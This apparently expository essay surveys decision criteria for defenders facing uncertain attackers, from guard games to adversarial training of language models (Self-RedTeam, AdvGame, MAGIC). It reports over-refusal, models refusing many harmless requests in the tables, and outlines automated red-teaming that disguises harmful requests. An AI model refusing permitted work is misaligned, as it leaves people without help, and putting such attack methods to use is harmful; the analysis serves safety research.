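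A bank has good records of ordinary fraud but may have none of a new method. It can often still decide whether to adopt a control by using what Sunstein calls break-even analysis. In his example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method can't settle the decision if the range of benefits includes the cost. Suppose a fraud control costs $10 million, including business lost when it wrongly turns customers away, and would prevent losses of between $2 million and $60 million. A bank following maximin would adopt it to avoid the $60 million loss. But a bank that adopted a hundred such controls would spend $1 billion and might prevent only $200 million of fraud. As long as the bank can absorb losses of this size and refund its customers, it should estimate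 what each control is likely to save.

By contrast, the bank may have no useful record of attacks in which an intruder orders transfers from the bank's own accounts, and one such attack could make it insolvent. Requiring a second employee to approve large transfers takes a few minutes. All three conditions hold, so it is reasonable to plan for the worst, although the intruder probably has nothing against the bank and only wants its money.

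The developer of an AI system that answers scientific questions might fear that it will help somebody kill thousands of people. Such attacks are so rare that their past frequency is little help in estimating how much the system would add to the danger. The deaths would be irreversible, whether the person responsible was a terrorist or a reckless experimenter. So two of the conditions largely hold. The remaining one depends on what the safeguard blocks, because few people legitimately need instructions for assembling a weapon, but many need help with biology.

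Suppose an attack would do 1,000,000 units of harm, and a safeguard would stop the system from contributing to one. Refusing only weapons instructions would do 1 unit of harm, and refusing all biology questions would do 10,000. If the developer judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff, she should prefer a safeguard to none when the highest attack probability she takes seriously is above the safeguard's harm divided by the attack's harm. That threshold is 1 in a million for the narrow refusals and 1 percent for the broad ones. If her range of probabilities runs from 0 to 0.1 percent, she should adopt the narrow refusals and reject the broad ones, whereas maximin would recommend either over having no safeguard.

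She hardly needs maximin to justify the narrow refusals, since even Harsanyi would support them if his single estimate were above 1 in a million. The size of the set matters for the broad refusals, but there the worst case may not favour refusing. Sunstein warns that precautions can also prevent "miracles", unlikely but enormous benefits. A system that refuses every question about biology might fail to help someone find a treatment for a natural pandemic, which could kill as many people as the attack the developer fears. If she takes both possibilities seriously, each policy has a catastrophic worst case, and maximin no longer gives her a clear reason to refuse.

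## Criteria between the worst case and the best guess

Maximin gives a defender no guidance when all her options have the same worst case. Suppose the guard game has a third target, C, which no guard can protect, and the defender loses 5 if the attacker strikes it. Her worst possible payoff is now −5 whatever she does with the guard. Tossing a coin between A and B is a maximin strategy, but so is sending the guard home. She doesn't need probabilities to see that sending him home is a mistake, because a guard at A or B reduces the harm from some attacks and increases it from none.

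### Choosing among maximin strategies

The simplest repair keeps maximin and adds a tie-break. Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics that plans for the worst values of uncertain quantities. In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2014) argue that its standard methods can pick needlessly poor solutions. They propose choosing, among the options with the best worst case, one that no other option beats in any case without doing worse in another.

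| Schedule | Loss if he strikes A | Loss if he strikes B | Loss if he strikes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard sent home | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Always at A | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The coin toss and the permanent guard at A both beat sending the guard home, but neither beats the other. The defender could choose between them with a rough forecast. If the forecast gives every target some chance of attack, no other option can beat the one with the highest expected payoff everywhere. Or she could apply maximin again to A and B alone, which leads to the coin toss.

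*Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* reports significant potential gains from such choices in managing investments, inventories and projects, with little extra computation. But an attacker may study a guard schedule before choosing a target, which customers don't do with an inventory plan. Suppose a strike on C is worth 0.8 to him. If the guard is at A on 70 percent of days, at B on 25 percent and off duty on the other 5 percent, the attacker expects 0.9 from A, 0.75 from B and 0.8 from C. He strikes A, and the defender loses 0.3 on average. If she posts the guard at A on the days off, the new schedule is at least as good for her against any given attack. But the attacker now expects only 0.75 from A or B, so he strikes C and she loses 5.

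### Minimax regret

A tie-break doesn't help when the only maximin strategy is wasteful. In a version of the game without C, the defender loses 5 from a strike on B if it is unguarded and 4 if it is guarded. She still loses 1 from a strike on A if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. She loses more from a strike on B, even when it is guarded, than from any strike on A, so her only maximin strategy is to always guard B.

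Minimax regret keeps her largest regret, the shortfall from what she could have had if she had known the attacker's type, as small as possible. If *b*ₜ(*x*) is again the response of type *t* to the schedule *x*, and *U* is her uncertainty set, she chooses *x* to reach

min over *x* of [ max over *t* in *U* of ( max over *x′* of *d*(*x′*, *b*ₜ(*x′*)) − *d*(*x*, *b*ₜ(*x*)) ) ].

Suppose she may face either of two thieves, one who wants only what is at A and one who wants only what is at B. Each strikes his target no matter how she guards it.

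| Schedule | Loss to the thief who wants A | Loss to the thief who wants B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at B (maximin) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Coin toss (minimax regret) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Always at A | 0 | 5 | 1 |

She would lose 4 to the second thief even if she knew he was coming, so that 4 doesn't count as regret. For the same reason, a target that nobody can defend drops out of the calculation.

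The two criteria can also differ in the original guard game. Suppose the attacker is watching, and he values A at either 3 or 1 and B at 1. If he values A at 3, the coin toss makes the defender's expected loss 1/4 higher than necessary. If he values A at 1, guarding A three-quarters of the time has the same effect. Guarding A five-eighths of the time limits the excess to 1/8 in both cases.

*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) applies minimax regret when the defender knows only an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs. It compares minimax regret with maximin only in a game with three targets and one guard.

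| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Coverage under maximin | Coverage under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 100% | 34% |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0% | 22% |

The attacker gains between 0 and 10 by attacking an unguarded target and loses between 0 and 4 by attacking a guarded one. Maximin keeps the guard at target 1, where guarding improves the defender's payoff from an attack by only 1. Its largest regret is 11, because if the attacker cares only about target 2, the defender gets −6 when she could have had 5.

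Nguyen and colleagues give the largest regret of the other schedule as 6.2, but by their definition it seems to be nearly 8. Suppose an attacker gains 2.07 from target 1 if it is unguarded, loses 4 if it is guarded, and cares very little about the other targets. He strikes target 1, and the defender gets −6.66. If she had put slightly more coverage there and the rest at target 2, he would have struck target 2 and she would have got about 1.2. Her largest regret is still well below 11, and her guarantee falls only from −6 to −6.66.

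Their algorithm starts with a sample of possible attacker payoffs and finds the schedule with the lowest regret on that sample. It then finds the payoffs that would make the defender regret that schedule most, adds them to the sample and repeats. With 50 targets this takes about ten minutes. The defender can also use regret to decide what information to gather. In simulated games, asking an expert about the targets that mattered most for regret reduced regret faster than asking about targets at random.

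Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, use the same criterion, regret, to place intrusion sensors when the attacker may have any of several goals, in both zero-sum and general-sum games. Regret can differ from maximin even when each attacker type gains exactly what the defender loses, because one type may be able to do great damage wherever the sensors are placed. Maximin then focuses on limiting that type's damage, while regret counts only the damage that a better placement could have prevented.

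A well-known drawback of minimax regret is that an option the defender never uses can change her choice. In the example with two thieves, suppose that instead of employing the guard she could spend 1.5 on a safe at B, which would reduce the damage from a strike there to 1.5. Including the cost of the safe, she would lose 2.5 to the thief who wants A and 3 to the one who wants B. Her smallest possible loss to the second thief falls from 4 to 3, so the coin toss now has a regret of 1.5. Her lowest possible regret is now 1, which she gets by keeping the guard at B instead of tossing the coin, even though she doesn't buy the safe.

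### Safety floors

A defender may have a good guess about the attacker and still want to limit what she loses if it is wrong. She can choose the lowest average payoff she is willing to risk, *f*, and then do as well as possible against the attacker she expects:

max over *x* of *d*(*x*, *b*(*x*)), subject to *d*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *f* for every *y*.

Suppose the guard in the original game expects the attacker to value A at 3 and to observe her schedule. With a payoff floor of −0.6, she can guard A on up to 60 percent of days. If she guards it that often and her guess is right, she loses 0.4 on average. A floor of −0.5 requires the maximin coin toss, and a floor of −0.75 allows the full Stackelberg schedule.

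Between those two floors, she gains 0.01 against the expected attacker for each 0.01 of guarantee she gives up. As before, if the alternative is an attacker who always does his worst, this trade improves her average result only if the expected attacker is more likely than not. In that case, her only reason to stop short of the three-quarters schedule is that she can't tolerate the larger loss.

Other games have different exchange rates. In Okamoto and colleagues' convoy example, using the top road 1 percentage point more often reduces the harm from the expected attacker by 0.03 and raises the worst-case harm by 1.02, which is why the threshold is 97 percent. The rate can also jump. If attacking in the guard game reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.8, a defender with a floor of −0.70 loses 0.3 a day, while a floor of −0.74 lets her deter him completely. She should therefore check how much a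 slightly lower floor would gain her before she chooses one.

A floor is useless if she has an undefendable target such as C, because every schedule then has the same guarantee.

### Safe equilibrium

A defender who sets a floor has to decide how much she can bear to lose. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) instead has her estimate how likely the opponent is to behave irrationally. The opponent does whatever is worst for her with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response to her strategy. Her own strategy must be a best response to this mixture. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance. The result is a Nash equilibrium when ε is 0, and her strategy is maximin when ε is 1. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists and that finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

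In the guard game, the defender is willing to randomise only if A and B are equally likely to be struck. If she guards A between half and three-quarters of the time, a malicious attacker strikes B and a rational one strikes A, so the two are equally likely only when ε is 1/2. When ε is lower, she has to guard A three-quarters of the time, which makes the rational attacker indifferent, so he can strike B often enough to restore the balance. When ε is higher, she has to guard each target half the time, which makes the malicious attacker indifferent instead. Her strategy therefore switches from Nash to maximin at ε = 1/2, the same break-even probability as in the exchange for a safety floor.

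The change can be more gradual in larger games. This table shows Ganzfried's three-target example, with guarantees calculated from his payoffs.

| Chance that the opponent is malicious | Coverage of the three targets | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31.4% | 31%, 47%, 22% (Nash) | −3.06 |
| 31.4% to 56.9% | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 56.9% | 61%, 1%, 37% (maximin) | −0.96 |

Requiring a minimum payoff is closely related to assigning a probability to the worst case. Ganzfried cites a result for zero-sum games in which the opponent follows a forecast with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. The best strategy against this opponent is also the best response to the forecast among strategies that guarantee some minimum payoff.

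Ganzfried adds that an "irrational" opponent may simply value the targets differently than the defender assumes. That is a good reason not to set ε to 0. But such an opponent is unlikely to choose the attack that is worst for the defender every time, so the malicious part of the mixture may be too pessimistic.

### Limits on the attacker's mistakes

The defender could instead assume that the attacker makes mistakes, but that bad mistakes are rarer or cost him more. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, objected to methods that allow for mistakes only up to a fixed size, because a slightly larger mistake can still be disastrous. Their method, MATCH, caps the defender's extra loss from any mistake at β times what the mistake costs the attacker. In the guard game, she should guard A with probability

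(1 + 3β)/(2 + 4β).

The defender guards A with probability 1/2 when β is 0, as in maximin, and this probability approaches the Stackelberg value of 3/4 as β grows. When β is 1, she guards A two-thirds of the time. If the attacker then strikes B by mistake, he gives up 1/3 on average and she loses an extra 1/3.

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on 363 people recruited online, who played attackers in 8,823 games across 104 settings. The players saw how often each gate was guarded and could earn 15 cents a point in a few randomly chosen games. MATCH did at least as well as a leading method based on an explicit model of human error in over 90 percent of the settings. The researchers used β = 1 throughout, without tuning it.

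Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a criterion with no such number to choose in *Monotonic Maximin* (2013). They assume only that the attacker strikes better targets at least as often as worse ones, and equally good targets equally often, judged by their value to him. The defender plans for the worst behaviour that fits this assumption. For any schedule she chooses, the worst such attacker spreads his strikes evenly over some number of his best targets, so she has only as many cases to check as there are targets.

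In the guard game, suppose she guards A between half and three-quarters of the time. She loses at most 1/2 to an attacker who always strikes his best target, and exactly 1/2 to one who strikes both targets equally often. Against these two types of attacker, all these schedules therefore give the same guarantee as maximin, so she no longer has a reason to prefer the coin toss. She can guard A just under three-quarters of the time and lose only about 1/4 if he makes no mistakes.

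The guarantee can also be higher than under maximin. In an example with three targets, Jiang and colleagues' schedule guarantees −3.65 against such attackers, compared with −4.38 under maximin. But their schedule covers the third target only 10 percent of the time and leaves the attacker indifferent between the second and third targets. The criterion assumes that he then strikes the two equally often. If he always struck the third, the defender would lose 8.81 on average.

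In simulated games with six targets and three guards, where the two sides' payoffs were unrelated, the new criterion averaged 0.37 and maximin averaged −0.026. The researchers tested against the worst attacker who satisfied their assumption, so their criterion was bound to score higher, and only the size of the difference is informative. The difference shrank as the games came closer to zero-sum, where the two criteria coincide.

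### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis relies on probabilities much more heavily. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, have the defender assign probabilities to everything she doesn't know about the attacker, including his payoffs, beliefs, resources and way of making decisions. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She draws one possible attacker at random from these distributions.
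2. She solves his problem to find out what he would do.
3. She repeats this many times and uses the frequencies of his choices as her forecast.
4. She picks the option with the highest expected payoff under the forecast.

Suppose the attacker in the guard game values B at 1 and can see the schedule. The defender thinks A is worth between 1 and 5 to him, with all values equally likely. When she guards A with probability *p*, he strikes A if he values it at *p*/(1 − *p*) or more.

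| Plan | Chance that the guard is at A | Chance that he strikes A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Adversarial risk analysis | 65% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Best guess, that A is worth 3 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |

Relying on the best guess is no better than tossing a coin here. Half the possible attackers value A at less than 3, and they switch to B, which is unguarded three-quarters of the time. The 65 percent schedule does better because it accounts for these attackers.

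If the attacker can't see the schedule, the defender also has to forecast what he expects her to do, which may depend on what he thinks she expects of him. Banks and colleagues say that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead, so she can usually stop there, but each step still adds quantities she has to estimate.

Banks and colleagues also criticise game theory for assuming that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, which leads to expensive defences. This complaint is fair about maximin, but not about Stackelberg commitment. They accept that none of their criticisms of game theory is decisive.

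*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies the method to convoys. A traveller chooses a route through a city during an insurgency while an opponent tries to make her choice less profitable. The traveller gained an advantage from using adversarial risk analysis, although the study considers only opponents who know all the payoffs and costs. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) uses similar averages over attacker types to place decoys in a computer network. It updates the probabilities as the defender observes events, which leaves the defender open to deception.

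The probabilities may also leave out some of the defender's uncertainty. As *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains, she has to assume a mathematical form for the attacker's payoffs before she can assign probabilities to the details. If the form is wrong, the forecast may be wrong, and the method guarantees nothing. In the example, she loses 0.65 on average if A is worth only 1 to him. If she can't settle on one distribution, she could use several with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

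### What each criterion needs

| Criterion | What the defender must know or choose | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin with a tie-break | Her own payoffs | The best worst case, with no option that beats it everywhere | The attacker moves to a worse target in response |
| Minimax regret | The possible attacker types | The smallest possible shortfall from what she could have had | Large losses that she can't afford; unused options can change the choice |
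| Safety floor | A best guess about the attacker, and the most she can bear to lose | The chosen minimum | An undefendable target makes the floor useless |
| Safe equilibrium | The attacker's payoffs, and the chance that he is malicious | No fixed minimum; a best response to the assumed mixture | The chance is wrong, or his mistakes are less harmful than assumed |
| MATCH | The attacker's payoffs, and a value for β | A cap on her extra loss, in proportion to his own | The attacker's payoffs are wrong |
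| Monotonic maximin | How the attacker ranks the targets under each schedule | The best worst case if he strikes better targets at least as often | He concentrates on a target that he ranks equal or lower |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Probabilities for his payoffs and way of deciding | Nothing in the worst case; the best average if the probabilities are right | The probabilities or the assumed form of his payoffs are wrong |

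A defender can also combine these criteria. Suppose she uses adversarial risk analysis in the guard game, with A worth between 1 and 5 to the attacker, but adds a safety floor of −0.6. She then guards A on 60 percent of days instead of 65. Her expected loss rises by only about 0.01, from 0.414 to 0.425, because small changes near the best schedule hardly affect it. The most she can lose on average falls by about 0.05.

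## Training AI systems against worst-case attackers

Developers can build worst-case planning into an AI system through adversarial training, which means attacking the system while it learns. This training usually assumes a zero-sum attacker, although the people who attack AI systems mostly want something for themselves, such as a sale or a set of instructions.

### The min-max problem

Take a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as pictures into classes. Let *w* be its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let *z* be a picture whose correct class is *c*. The set *S*(*z*) contains every altered version of the picture that the attacker may use. Training looks for the weights that reach

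min over *w* of average over (*z*, *c*) of [ max over *z′* in *S*(*z*) of loss(*w*, *z′*, *c*) ].

In practice it goes like this:

1. The training program takes a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Holding the weights fixed, it searches each *S*(*z*) for the version with the highest loss. This is the inner attack.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on those versions. This is the outer update.
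4. It repeats the process with a new batch.

*S*(*z*) is the uncertainty set. For images, it usually contains every version that differs from the original by no more than a small fixed amount, so that a person would hardly notice the change. The set contains attacks instead of attacker types because a zero-sum attacker always uses the most damaging attack available. This training does not guarantee robustness to changes outside the set.

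Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier can recognise animals by their shape, which is right 90 percent of the time, or by faint textures, which is right 99 percent of the time. If attackers can change the textures at will but not the shape, a classifier that relies on texture gets every attacked picture wrong, while one that relies on shape is still right 90 percent of the time. Adversarial training therefore favours shape, which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 9 percentage points. Relying on shape gives higher overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 9 percent of the pictures, since 99 × (1 − 1/11) = 90. The formula does not include the share of pictures attacked because it treats every picture as attacked.

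Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that many researchers had come to believe robustness and accuracy might be irreconcilable. More recent results for language models suggest that the trade-off varies a good deal between methods. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared several defences for small Llama models, including their own method, AdvGame. Two of the others were LifelongSA, which trains a defending model and an attacking model in turn, and LAT, which attacks the model's internal activations instead of its inputs.

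| Model | Exam questions right (MMLU) | Reasoning problems right (BBH) | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests answered when they look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 69% | 72% | 59% | 99% |
| LifelongSA | 60% | 67% | 0.1% | 11% |
| LAT | 67% | 15% | 6% | 68% |
| AdvGame | 69% | 72% | 6% | 70% |

(LifelongSA and LAT started from Llama 3, which Paulus and colleagues consider similar on most tests.)

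The model that gave harmful answers least often also refused almost nine in ten of the harmless requests. AdvGame's accuracy on the exam and reasoning questions barely fell, but it still refused three in ten harmless requests, so accuracy alone understates the loss in helpfulness. Small differences in training may also affect how often a model refuses. On another test of harmless requests, the LAT model in this comparison answered 62 percent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied LAT to Llama 3.1 and found that the share answered fell from 92 percent to 0.4 percent.

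### Spammers with aims of their own

Researchers use "non-zero-sum" in two senses when they write about adversarial training. Sometimes they mean that the real attacker has aims of his own.

Suppose an email provider can choose between two filters that block the same small number of wanted messages. One looks for links to known spam shops and catches 95 percent of spam. The other looks at the general wording and catches 80 percent. A worst-case designer picks the second, because a spammer could delete the link and the first filter would then catch nothing. But a spammer who wants sales will keep the link, since a message without one sells nothing. By planning for an attack that nobody would make, the designer lets through 20 percent of spam instead of 5 percent.

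The spammer might instead move his shop to a new address, which costs him money. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) builds such costs into a model of spam filtering. The filter's designer and the spammer each have a cost function, and the two need not be opposed. The spammer's cost rises the more he changes a message. The designer looks for a Nash equilibrium instead of a worst case. If there were several equilibria, she might prepare for one while the spammer played another, so the paper gives conditions that guarantee there is only one. It then derives two kinds of spam filter from that equilibrium.

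Adversarial training can also account for the attacker's aims through the uncertainty set. If the designer limits *S*(*z*) to messages with a link, she can plan for the worst case and still choose the better filter. She then has to be right about what spammers need, as with any robust commitment.

### A worst-case goal with two training objectives

Robey and colleagues use "non-zero-sum" in the other sense. They keep the worst-case goal of making as few mistakes as possible against the most damaging permitted change. They argue that training can reach this goal only if the attacker and the defender optimise different quantities.

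The difficulty arises because neural networks learn through small adjustments to their weights. A classifier's error on one picture is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves this number unchanged, so it can't be used to determine which way to adjust them. Engineers therefore substitute a smooth loss, most often cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

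For the defender, cross-entropy is a sound substitute for classification error. If the logarithm is to base 2, cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong, because a wrong model gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2. Cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the error, and the defender lowers that bound by reducing it. But the attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily do that.

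Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible results of an attack. Here is their example with ten classes and numbers filled in:

| Result of the attack | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Is the model wrong? | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unsure among all ten classes | 0.11 | 0.10 | No | 3.18 | −0.01 |
| Model torn between two classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | 1.03 | 0.02 |

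An attack that maximises cross-entropy can choose an input that the model still classifies correctly over one that it gets wrong. Training against such attacks therefore doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that cause errors, and testing with them can make a model look more robust than it is.

They fix this by having the attacker maximise the margin in the last column, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The margin is above zero exactly when the model is wrong, and it changes smoothly enough for a program to optimise. The program runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the pictures this attack produces. The game is formally non-zero-sum because one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss, but the attacker is as hostile as before.

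In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the new attack matched AutoAttack, a much more complicated method that was then the leading test of robustness. Models trained against the new attack were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which a model becomes less robust to attacks on new pictures as training continues. These 2023 results are for small image classifiers, though Robey restated the argument in his 2025 doctoral thesis. The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the largest margin in the whole set, but in a large network it may find only a fairly large one.

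### Self-RedTeam and the value of refusing

With language models, the attacker rewrites a request and the defender is the model that responds. The uncertainty set is hard to write down because it contains every wording that keeps the request's meaning. Several research groups therefore train a second language model, or the same model in a second role, to search the set.

In Self-RedTeam, the system that Liu and colleagues developed, one model plays both roles. As attacker, it receives a harmful request and disguises it, or receives a harmless request and makes it look suspicious. As defender, it responds to the result. A separate judge model labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains or loses *h* depending on whether its response is harmless, and gains or loses *f* depending on whether it was right to refuse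 or answer. The attacker gets the same numbers with the signs reversed. With *h* = 2 and *f* = 1, these are the defender's scores:

| Request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Harmless | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The harmless requests stop the defender from learning to refuse everything. Both roles also get small bonuses for using the right format, and the attacker gets another for keeping the original intent. That last bonus reflects a real attacker's aims, since somebody who wants instructions for a crime gains nothing by asking for something else.

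Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of this game, in which an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0:

1. Suppose that in some Nash equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe response to a certain prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well.
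3. But the defender could refuse everything and get 0.
4. The defender's strategy was therefore not a best response, so this was not an equilibrium.

Refusing everything guarantees the defender a score of 0, so its security level, the highest score it can guarantee, is at least 0. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the security level against every attack, so every response in equilibrium must score at least 0. The proof uses no facts about language or how models learn.

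The 0 in the guarantee is the value of refusing. If a refusal scored −0.3, the same proof would guarantee −0.3, which still rules out an unsafe response at −1. If a refusal were as bad as an unsafe response, the guarantee would rule nothing out. With the scores used in training, refusing a harmless request scores *h* − *f* and giving a harmful answer to one scores *f* − *h*, so refusing scores higher only if the weight *h* is larger than the weight *f*. A developer who made *f* larger than *h* to discourage needless refusals would lose the guarantee.

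A similar tension appears in how Liu and colleagues connect the proof to the full training objective. They treat the extra bonuses as limits on which strategies are allowed, and they say the theorem still applies unchanged. But one of these limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. This excludes the defender who refuses everything, which the proof needs for its third step. A fallback that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones could replace it, but it would have to tell the two apart, which the attacker tries to make difficult.

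Self-RedTeam made five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters safer. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, the largest model's rate of harmful answers fell from 74 to 37 percent, and it still answered 97 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99 percent. A version trained against a fixed set of attacks gave harmful answers 51 percent of the time, so training against an attacker that kept adapting helped. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86 percent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the attacks in Self-RedTeam.

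The 37 percent rate of harmful answers reflects a compromise between safety and answer quality. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the game alone, the rate fell further, to 27 percent. But the model's responses were preferred to a reference model's only 21 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent before training. Mixing in ordinary examples of good answers raised the preference rate to 38 percent, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers from 27 to 37 percent.

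### Gibberish and the swapped reward

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker's task is too easy when its reward is the negative of the defender's. In AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. With exactly opposite rewards, the attacker can win by provoking gibberish, which neither answers nor deflects a request, so the defender gets little practice against attempts to extract anything harmful.

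They therefore swap the rewards instead of negating them. The attacker does well when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The table gives illustrative scores for a harmful request.

| Response | Defender | Attacker, if negated | Attacker, if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
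| Complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gibberish is worth as much to the attacker as compliance when the scores are negated, but it is worth nothing when they are swapped. The swap changes very little else. If gibberish were impossible, the swapped attacker's score would always be 1 minus the defender's, and the game would be strictly competitive. The attacker is therefore still fully opposed to the defender whenever the defender's response is intelligible. Swapped scores seem a good description of an attacker who wants instructions, but not of one who wants to make the service useless.

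The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam's actual scores. If its judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, gibberish counts as a harmless answer in the earlier table. On a harmful request, the attacker then scores −1 for gibberish, −3 for a refusal and 3 for a harmful answer, so it still has good reason to try to elicit harmful answers. On a harmless request, however, gibberish earns the defender the top score. Letting the defender respond with nonsense is also a problem, and may help explain why the quality of answers fell when Liu and colleagues trained on the game alone.

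Paulus and colleagues compare the two systems directly. All the figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen 7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
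| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Quality of answers, Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame does better on most of these tests, and by a wide margin on Qwen. But it refuses slightly more harmless requests, and its Llama model does worse on DAN, a set of attack prompts found in the wild. The Llama comparison needs some caution because Paulus and colleagues trained that version of Self-RedTeam from the published code. Their retrained model answered 73 percent of the harmless requests, while Liu and colleagues report 94 percent for their own Llama model, which also gave more harmful answers. The retrained model seems to strike a different balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, although the two groups also used different judges.

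The uncertainty set also matters here. Two attacks that adapt to the defender and use readable text succeeded against Self-RedTeam's Qwen model 37 and 40 percent of the time, and against AdvGame's 7 and 10 percent of the time. AdvGame's advantage disappeared against an attack that uses unreadable text, where the two models' rates were 23 and 25 percent. Paulus and colleagues deliberately kept their attacker close to ordinary language and suggest that a separate filter can catch unreadable attacks.

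It is harder to tell how much of AdvGame's success comes from swapping the rewards, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in three other ways. It uses separate models for attacker and defender, its judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time, and it generates training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model. Paulus and colleagues don't report a run that negates the rewards and changes nothing else, but their other experiments, all on Qwen, give some indication.

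| Version | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker doesn't learn better attacks | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| No running average | 19.9 | 49.5 |
| AdvGame with a training algorithm like Self-RedTeam's | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 |

Without the running average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on both tests, even though it still has the swapped rewards. The version most like Self-RedTeam, which keeps the swapped rewards and the separate models, beats Self-RedTeam by only 2 points on HarmBench but by 19 on WildJailbreak. These results don't show whether the swap accounts for part of the larger gap.

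### A guarantee for each response

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) favor zero-sum rewards but agree with Paulus and colleagues that the attacker and defender should be separate models. They also object that Self-RedTeam's guarantee holds only on average, because its proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, while a language model's responses to the same prompt vary randomly.

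Suppose the attacker can send either of two prompts. The best safe response to the first is a refusal, worth 0 to the defender, and the best safe response to the second is a helpful answer, worth 1. The defender always refuses the first. It responds to the second with the helpful answer half the time and an unsafe one, worth −1, the other half, for an average of 0. Since both prompts give the defender the same average, the attacker may as well always send the first. The defender then loses nothing by responding badly to the second, which it never receives. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even though anyone who sends the second prompt gets an unsafe response half the time.

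Wen and colleagues rule this out with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must respond as well as it can to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume, as Liu and colleagues do, that there is always a refusal or another safe response worth at least 0. Every response that can occur must then be worth at least 0, because the defender could raise its average reward by replacing any worse response with the safe one. This argument again depends mostly on the value of refusing. MAGIC's rewards have the same two parts as Self-RedTeam's, so the penalty for a needless refusal must again be smaller than the penalty for harm.

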